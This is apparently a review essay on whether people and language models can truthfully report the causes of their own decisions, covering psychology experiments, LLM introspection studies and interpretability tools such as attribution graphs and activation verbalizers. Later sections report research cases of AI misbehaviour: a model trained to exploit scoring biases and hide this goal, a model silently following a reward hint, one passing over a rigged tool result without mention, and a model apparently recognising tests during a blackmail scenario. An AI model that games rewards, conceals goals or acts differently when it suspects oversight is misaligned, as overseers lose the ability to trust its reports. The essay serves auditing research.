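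A simpler kind of training worked less well. Cheah and colleagues taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For random words, this raised the correlation between the models' replies and the truth to 0.537 for Llama and 0.552 for Qwen. But when asked to explain their decisions, the same models still left out the influence and often wrote that the word had not affected the decision. Learning to recognize an influence evidently doesn't teach a model to mention it unprompted. The exact size of the difference is uncertain, because for opinions the paper reports identical scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for recognizing influences after the simpler training and for mentioning them after reinforcement learning, and one pair may be a mistake.

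Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the original models' answers but did not update these records as training altered the models, so the trained models may have learned partly to describe how the original models decided. Their explanations also became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence, which reduces the risk of a false mention but gives the reader less information. The researchers found no sign that the models were copying out the question to make sure they included the inserted words.

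The main doubt is whether the models learned to report influences in general or only the types they were trained on. Llama showed some transfer after training on random words alone, scoring 0.178 for opinions. Training on opinions did not help it with random words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. People most need to hear about influences that nobody thought to include in the training, and this evidence suggests that an 8-billion-parameter model would usually fail to report them.

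## Whether people and models can report their own reasons

A report is grounded if the process it describes caused it, so that a different process would have led to a different report. The clerk who blamed the postcode for every refusal had never seen the program, so his report was not grounded and was accurate only by luck. Psychologists studied whether people's accounts of their own choices are grounded long before language models existed, and some of their methods can also be used on models.

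### Stockings and word pairs

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewers suggested it. Because the pairs were identical, knit or sheerness could not explain the preference.

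In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of target answers such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

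Some of those reasons may have been true. If the pairs raised the rate of target answers from 10 to 20 percent, about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the students left out a real influence than that any one student's reason was false. Language models similarly leave out the influence of planted hints.

People also name influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and left a description of the baby's messy crib out of some copies. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86 percent of those who read the description said it had increased the emotional impact.

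Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions from general beliefs about what causes what. For their main evidence, they described some of the experiments to people who had not taken part and asked what would influence them. These outsiders' predictions closely resembled the participants' mistaken reports, so the participants showed no sign of privileged access to their own reasons. Accurate reports can come from general beliefs too. A driver who says she stopped because the light changed is right, but anyone who knows the rules of the road would have said the same.

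Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They claimed that any access people have to their mental processes was not enough to produce accurate answers to questions asked seconds or minutes later, but they did not claim that people can never report those processes accurately.

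### Explaining a choice one did not make

False reports are easiest to recognize when the experimenter knows the real cause and the speaker does not. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the nerve fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Each half then receives information from only one side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left half controls speech.

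In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed two pictures at once to one such patient, known as P.S. His left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. They asked him to point to related pictures, and he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but his speaking hemisphere had not seen it. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. This is a clear confabulation, although it comes from a very unusual brain.

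Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. Their method, choice blindness, produces confabulation in people with intact brains. Participants look at two photographs of faces and say which is more attractive. They then receive the chosen photograph and explain their choice. On some trials, the experimenter uses a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph.

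In the first study, the experimenters switched the photographs in three of 15 trials. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87 percent of the switches at the time, and 70 percent remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the face they had not chosen had, so those features cannot have been the original reason. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the explanations for switched and unswitched faces did not differ significantly on measures such as certainty, specificity and emotion. A listener could not have used these qualities to tell which explanations were false.

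But choice blindness does not show that people have no access to their reasons. Some participants mentioned features of the face they had originally chosen while holding the other one, so they had kept some information about their real choice. A failure to object is also weak evidence that a person did not detect the switch at any level. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, published in 2025, reports evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect switches covertly. The confabulated reasons are still false, but people may have more information about their choice than they report.

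### When people report accurately

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not worked out when people's reports are accurate. They argued that people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. If someone asks about anything else, people have to infer the answer and may get it wrong. Reports are therefore most reliable when people think aloud during a task, or when someone asks for a specific memory immediately afterwards. Asking "How did you do these tasks?" after dozens of trials encourages people to theorize about what they did.

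Earlier researchers had claimed that people sorting cards stated one rule and followed another. Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment and found that the cards were ambiguous under the rules. In 34,408 trials, they found only 11 in which a person did not put the card where that person had said it would go.

Ericsson and Simon also explain why some reports are better evidence than others. People who say yes when asked whether they broke a problem into smaller goals may be guessing. But if they immediately describe particular goals that fit other evidence of how they solved it, their answer is much harder to explain unless they remembered those goals.

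The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. A shopper may be able to report accurately that she was looking at the knit of the stockings. But she sees only one arrangement, so she cannot directly observe that she would have chosen differently if the pairs had been in another order.

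Recent research is more favourable to introspection, at least for deliberate choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then to say how they had chosen. The researchers compared these reports with the process they inferred from the choices. Across five studies, accuracy varied a lot, but participants were often highly accurate, and more so than a group of decision scientists had predicted. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) links confident confabulation to decisions with only weak internal support, which could help explain why people explain their choices less accurately when the options are identical stockings than when they are homes.

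### Preferences that a model learned from choices alone

Researchers can control a language model's history in ways that psychologists cannot control a person's. Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious economic decisions in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), without describing the pattern, and found that the models could then describe it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues went further in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) by asking models to give numbers.

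They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. To score an option, the researchers multiplied each attribute, rescaled to a common range, by its weight and added up the results. The character always preferred the option with the higher score:

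score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

In a simpler case with two attributes, suppose Macbeth's weights are −50 for floor area and 80 for quiet. A large, noisy flat with values of 0.9 and 0.2 scores −45 + 16 = −29. A smaller, quieter one with values of 0.3 and 0.6 scores −15 + 48 = 33, so he chooses it.

The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data never included the weights, and the models couldn't guess them from common sense because they were random. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer a low ceiling as a high one. The researchers then used new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

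The models were asked in separate conversations how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They could not see their earlier choices, so they could not work out the weights from them. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights that guided their choices.

| | Original model | After training on choices | After further training on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
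| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The first column tests whether the models could have guessed the weights. The original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences, answered the same questions, and their answers had almost no relation to the weights that the trained models used. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29 percent of the variation in the weights. For the last column, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The results approach the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people, about 0.80.

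The further training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. This result is weaker evidence that the models can access their own decision processes. A model that assumes most people like quiet will tend to choose quiet flats and report a high weight for quiet, but an outsider with the same assumption could make the same report.

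The main results with random weights rule out that kind of guess, but a model's report could still be accurate without being caused by its decision process. Training on Macbeth's choices might have separately taught the model to choose quiet flats and to say that Macbeth valued quiet. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim that the models introspected.

### Testing what causes the report

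In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside models for evidence of a common cause. They use "faithfulness" for the match between a model's reported weights and its choices, and "grounding" for whether the report arises from the process it describes. The discussion below calls the match "accuracy" because a report could match the choices by luck.

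They repeated the training on Qwen3 models of several sizes. They left each original network unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to its layers. Models of every size learned to make the right choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new preferences accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative correlations, which the researchers cannot explain.

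The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose well long before it could report well. The researchers saved two versions of it during one training run:

| | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between intended weights and choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between reported weights and choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Nobody had trained the model to report anything, so something else about it must have changed between the two versions. To find out what, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more of the 64 layers and measured when the choices and reports lost their connection to the intended weights. In the later version this happened five to six layers earlier, which suggests the information about preferences had moved to earlier layers. They hypothesize that a network can put this information into words only if it is available before the layers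 that produce the wording.

They tested this hypothesis on a model with 14 billion parameters, which had not learned to report accurately when they trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which forced the model to store the preferences early, its reports became markedly more accurate. This is good evidence that the location matters, because the researchers changed it deliberately.

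The researchers then tested whether the same parts of the network produced the choices and the reports. They trained a small new adapter on each of the two saved versions, using the same data about one new character. They repeated this for many characters and kept 32 pairs in which both adapters made good choices but only the one built on the later version reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of each adapter contributed to the choices and how much to the reports, then measured how similar the two sets of contributions were, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

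The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate group, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate group. The researchers checked these estimates by keeping only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and testing it on the other. The accurate reporters needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

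This is the best evidence so far that a model's report of a preference can be grounded, and the measurement doesn't require anyone to read the report. However, all 32 pairs were built on the same two saved versions, so any other difference between those versions could have affected every pair. The scores in the two groups also overlap, so the method cannot reliably identify an individual accurate reporter. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an adapter with accurate reports but a low similarity score might be a "correct confabulator", which would put it in the same position as the clerk.

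### Training a model to explain its own computation

Training may produce accurate reports if they do not appear on their own. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model learns to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it. They kept the model under study fixed and trained two explainers, a copy of that model and a different model, on the results of experiments on it.

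One task comes close to the refused applicant's question. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: B", and recorded whether its answer changed when they removed the hint. The explainers had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. In a second task, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a different prompt, and the explainers had to predict the effect on the output.

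| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Fully correct about removing the hint | Fully correct about replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The copy clearly had an advantage, while the untrained model was nearly useless. The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change the answer only 8.6 percent of the time, although the answer changed in about half the cases. The result is consistent with the finding that a model's own explanations help readers predict its decisions slightly better than other models' explanations do.

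It is less clear why the copy has an advantage. It could predict the answer without the hint by working through the question itself, since its computation is almost the same as the original's. The same difficulty arises in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, at least on simple tasks. A model can do this by computing the answer it would give, without detecting why it would give it.

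A third task suggests that the advantage comes from having similar activations. The explainers had to describe what kind of text made a pattern of activation strong in Llama 3.1 8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model from the same family, scored 77.0, not significantly different from the copy. This result is useful for building explanation tools, but it makes "privileged access" a less fitting name for what the training uses.

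### Detecting an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested for a causal link by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report changed. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and grounded. The model must also be unable to infer its state from text it has already written, and it must have represented the fact that it is in that state, not merely put the state into words. A model might fail this last condition if researchers push it towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, since it may say "love" only because that word has become more likely.

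Lindsey obtained the activation pattern for a word by recording a model's activations when someone asked about that word and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it and, while adding the pattern to its activations, asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, said the model detected a thought before mentioning the word, and identified the concept.

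Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never claimed to detect a thought. Injections also did not make Claude more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it agreeable.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had influenced its wording even though the model did not report it. Lindsey warns that even in successful trials the model may confabulate its descriptions of how the thought felt, since the experiment checks only whether it detects and names the concept.

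Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, as if Claude had written it. Claude called the word an accident in its next turn. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its account of what it had meant to say therefore depended on those earlier activations, and altering them could make the account false.

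### Could the input alone explain it?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such experiments have not established introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. The second is that the model must represent something about its own representations, such as that someone has altered them. Everything a language model does uses its internal states, so using them is not enough. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, and it would often be right without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

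A model's guesses about its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token, show why the first condition matters. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a model seemed able to report whether its temperature was high or low. But when asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and another model that saw only the text could guess the temperature just as well. Nisbett and Wilson had used the same kind of comparison with outsiders.

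Singh and colleagues applied this test to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which suggested that it could detect its own activations. But when the groups came from the main directions of variation in the activations, a simple classifier did as well or better, even though it saw only the numerical codes for the words before the network had processed them.

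Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels used to define the groups that followed moral content, so that the groups no longer tracked anything meaningful in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. This result removes the evidence that the model had access to its activations. The model may still have had access and failed because an arbitrary pattern is hard to learn from a few examples.

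Lindsey's experiment is harder to dismiss, because nothing in the prompt indicates which trials include an injection or which concept was injected. Singh and colleagues accept that it meets their first condition. But they object that an injection also makes the model's state unusual, so the model could be detecting that something is odd without detecting an injection. To separate the two, they added trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept.

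They could not run the version of Claude that Lindsey had tested, so they used open models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced his basic pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of correct detections. But when the models could choose only between an injected thought and no injected thought, they also often classified the obsessive prompts as injections. Neither option described what had happened, so the researchers added a third, for manipulation through the text. Llama still performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

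These results undermine the claim that the open models recognize interventions on their activations. They are weaker evidence about Claude, and they do not overturn Lindsey's finding that changing the activations changed the report. Claude could not tell which concept to name just by detecting that something was odd, although the injected pattern could supply the name by making related words more likely. Lindsey concedes that the model may have registered only that a thought was unusual, and that he has not directly shown that it represents its own states. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models cannot introspect.

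Aoki and colleagues made the test stricter by holding the visible text constant. They asked four open models to repeat one fixed sentence and maximize a score that secretly depended on their activations, for example how positive the activations were about the sentence. A model could raise the score reliably only by changing its internal state. Over 50 turns, the measured positivity rose similarly whether the score rewarded it, penalized it or was random. The statistically significant differences were small and inconsistent. The test measured control, so a model might fail it and still be able to report a state it cannot change.

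The objection about inputs is weakest against the random weights used by Plunkett and colleagues, because nothing in the question reveals them. Singh and colleagues agree that those controls are strong, but point out that the model may be stating stored knowledge about its preferences rather than monitoring a decision as it happens. That difference matters less to a refused loan applicant than whether the report is grounded. She needs the reason the lender's chatbot gives to change when the real reason changes, even if the chatbot does not represent its own representations. The shared computation that Atkinson and colleagues measured is evidence of this dependence, but they found it for stable preferences made up of five numbers, and a loan refusal may depend on much more.

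## Descriptions read from a model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a network can test an explanation without relying on the model's own report of its reasons. They can alter an internal state and see whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. But they first need a description of what the internal states represent, and the descriptions their tools produce can also be inaccurate.

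### From Dallas to Austin

Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". It might reach this answer by first identifying the state as Texas and then finding its capital, or by using a link between Dallas and Austin that it memorized from similar sentences in its training data.

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method here as for the sum of 36 and 59. A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. They therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million components, most of them inactive at any moment, and labelled components by the texts that activate them. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active components influenced one another and the output on this one prompt. In the graph, components for "Dallas" activated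 components for "Texas", which combined with components for "capital" to favour "Austin".

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" components weakened the "Texas" components but hardly affected those that prepare the model to name a capital. The model then named the capitals of other states. When the researchers next suppressed the "Texas" components and activated the "California" ones, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

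The swap shows that the network can get from a represented state to its capital. It doesn't quite show that the network did so in the original run, since a strong enough signal for California might override a memorized answer. But the researchers also suppressed each group of components separately, and the main effects matched the graph. Together, these tests are good evidence that "Texas" helped produce "Austin". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, because the test does not depend on the explanation and could have refuted it.

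"Texas" is still only part of the reason. The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Passing an intervention test doesn't show that something is the main cause, either. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". When the researchers suppressed the components that represent the scorer's biases, the answer changed to "vegetables". Yet the graph showed that this pathway was weaker than others that led to "chocolate" from ordinary cooking components, such as those for herbs, without involving the scorer. Someone who ran only the suppression test would have found a real cause but probably overestimated its importance.

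#### The cost, and the replacement model

Each graph takes a lot of expert work, on top of the computation needed to train the replacement model. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the method is sound in principle but cannot scale to models that people use billions of times a day.

The replacement model has the same problem as LIME. It is a surrogate that researchers judge by how closely it matches the original, but a close match does not prove that it works in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues make up the difference on each prompt with correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original network's attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions in the text, without explaining them.

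Some of the intervention tests are weaker than they look, because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on components before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. The researchers therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's final output. Šekrst and Geld accept that this keeps the check partly independent, because the original model produced "Sacramento". But the altered components still belong to the replacement model.

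### Turning an activation into English

A quicker approach is to train a language model to describe activations in words. The difficulty is that nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there are no right answers to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by testing whether another model can rebuild the activation from the description. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the model under study:

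1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description consisting of four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing the activation, and outputs a list of numbers as its estimate of what the activation was.

Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

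FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers, and E means the average over many activations. If always guessing the average activation gives a mean squared error of 10 and the reconstructions give 3, the FVE is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Perfect reconstructions would score 1.

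The systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE formula compares lists of numbers and does not assess the statements in the descriptions, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70 percent of those statements are true.

In some early experiments, the descriptions degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising, because the two copies had developed a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries. They produced these by giving Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asking what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one stopped. The verbalizer therefore learned to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses. This first stage gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and during later training a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned.

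The final descriptions seem to carry their information in their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and these changes would probably have destroyed a code hidden in the exact wording.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should make it possible to change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it had written the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues had used attribution graphs to find the same kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

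The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted the original and edited descriptions into two activations. Writing Δ for the difference between them, the researchers then altered the model's real activation at the line break:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the change relative to the original activation. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the procedure worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change Opus's rhyme.

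A second experiment addresses the objection that adding a signal for "mouse" would make any model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. The system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the conversation, said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user then asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead, and applied the resulting change at one position in the prompt. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change was less effective. The edit only replaced "reward" with "penalty", so it could not have worked simply by making the model more likely to write a word in the new text.

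But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld also offer a weaker interpretation. The altered activation carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the activation was the model's belief about the reward, but under this weaker interpretation the experiment shows only that the activation affects the choice.

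### False statements about the text

The description of the rabbit couplet also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. Such confabulations are common. To study them, the researchers ran the verbalizer on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the statements it could check and compare them with the texts.

Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description said the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage did not mention. Most of the false statements were, like this one, related to the passage's subject.

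Training did not reduce the problem. The rate of false statements stayed about the same while the reconstructions improved, and the quality of the writing declined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell which statements to trust, and found two that help a little:

- True statements were more likely to appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers checked this over the last ten tokens of each text.
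- Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the results varied so much that this test says little about any single statement.

Both findings concern statements about the input, which anyone can check against the text. The rate of false statements could be higher for statements about the model's plans or reasons, because there is no similar record to check them against.

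### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction score cannot show that a description is faithful, because a description can identify an activation well enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it and still be wrong about what that activation does.

One example is a description that links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words to rebuild the activation. If so, someone could delete the claim about softening bad news without lowering the score. They could also replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would fall only to the extent that the new words pointed towards a different activation. Altering the activation would distinguish the true version from the false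 one, because the two predict different effects on the model's behaviour.

The same could happen at the lender. Suppose its chatbot refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but its activations also represent her low income, which the application mentions. The verbalizer might write "low income, so the model is about to refuse". This would help reconstruct the activation, which contains both the income and the coming refusal. But the word "so" wrongly presents her income as the cause, and the training has no direct way to penalize that error. The applicant would receive the same false reason as in the original letter, but it would now appear to come from the model's internal activity.

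In the deletion results, true statements mattered more to the reconstruction than false ones, but this does not clearly answer the objection. Šekrst and Geld point out that all the deleted statements were about the input text. False statements also mattered more when they were close to the subject than when they were unrelated to it. One would expect this pattern if the score rewards closeness to the right activation and true statements help only because they tend to be closer.

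Šekrst and Geld's argument is convincing against statements about causes, but less so against statements about what an activation contains. If an activation represents a plan to write "rabbit", a description that leaves out the rabbit will probably reconstruct it less well, so training somewhat favors descriptions that mention the plan. They accept that such words can affect the score. But the score doesn't show whether or how the rest of the network uses the plan.

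### Checking descriptions by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who do not treat the score as proof, recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes, using them to form hypotheses, and testing those hypotheses with other methods.

In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that components for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and later outweighed those for the tool's result.

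The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it is much weaker evidence for the conclusion about deception, which still rests mainly on the descriptions.

Another case has better independent evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one conversation the model replied in Russian, and descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the text offered any plausible clue, such as the word "vodka". Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. They searched and found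 such data, which confirmed a specific claim that the descriptions had led them to and that could easily have been false.

#### Does the model suspect a test?

Such checks are hardest to find for the states developers most want to detect. Developers test models in invented situations, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but did not. Its written reasoning contained no doubts about the situation, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

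To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions from 50 random tokens in each response and counted a response as showing awareness if any of them referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, reports awareness in 16 percent of responses in a test of destructive coding, though the model never expressed any suspicion in that test. It also reports awareness in 26 percent of responses on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and in under 1 percent of responses in ordinary conversations with users.

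No one can directly observe whether the model believed it was in a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure rose and fell when it should. The measure was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards those produced by a statement that the model was being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

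Šekrst and Geld reply that these checks show that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but not that the state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond in much the same way. Some of the researchers' own examples fit this reading. One description that they counted as showing awareness of being tested reads only "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognize a familiar kind of problem without concluding that it is being tested.

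The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

#### Testing the claims one by one

Šekrst and Geld therefore think the advice to confirm descriptions by other means works best where people need it least. A claim about a rhyme is easy to test, but a production model with a hidden goal comes with no record of that goal. They propose labelling any claim about what an activation does as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. They would also publish the rate of false statements about the input, as a minimum estimate of how often the other claims are wrong, and require more checking where mistakes would do more harm.

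An engineer can test a claim using the method from the rabbit experiment, by editing only that claim and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, the engineer can apply the difference between the two reconstructions to the model and see whether its behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true.

This would be an improvement, and it would probably catch the false causal claim in the lender's case, where altering the represented income should not change the refusal. But a negative result would be hard to interpret, because a true claim could still fail the test. The rhyme changed only half the time even though there was good evidence of a plan.

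### More than the prompt reveals

A true description may still tell an investigator nothing she could not have learned from the prompt. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions often mention a user's gender or occupation when the conversation contains clues to it. They used five tasks of this kind to track the verbalizer's progress, and acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all of them. Success on these tasks therefore cannot show that the verbalizer has privileged access to the model's state.

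An auditing game is a better test. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit biases in its scoring program and to conceal this, like the model that recommended chocolate for soup. It had learned about the biases from invented documents describing a study at Oxford. Another language model, the auditor, had to find the motive behind the target's odd habits. According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the verbalizer and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools. When the researchers tried the verbalizer on a few prompts themselves, some descriptions named the Oxford study, even for generic prompts like "What is your hidden goal?"

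That information was not in the prompt, but it may not have come from the activation either. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the invented study and might have mentioned it regardless of the activation. However, when the researchers trained a verbalizer on a later layer of the target, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not the scoring program. Lindsey and colleagues had also found no components for that concept in the later layers. If the verbalizer were only repeating what it had learned, the choice of layer should have made less difference.

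#### Asking a question about an activation

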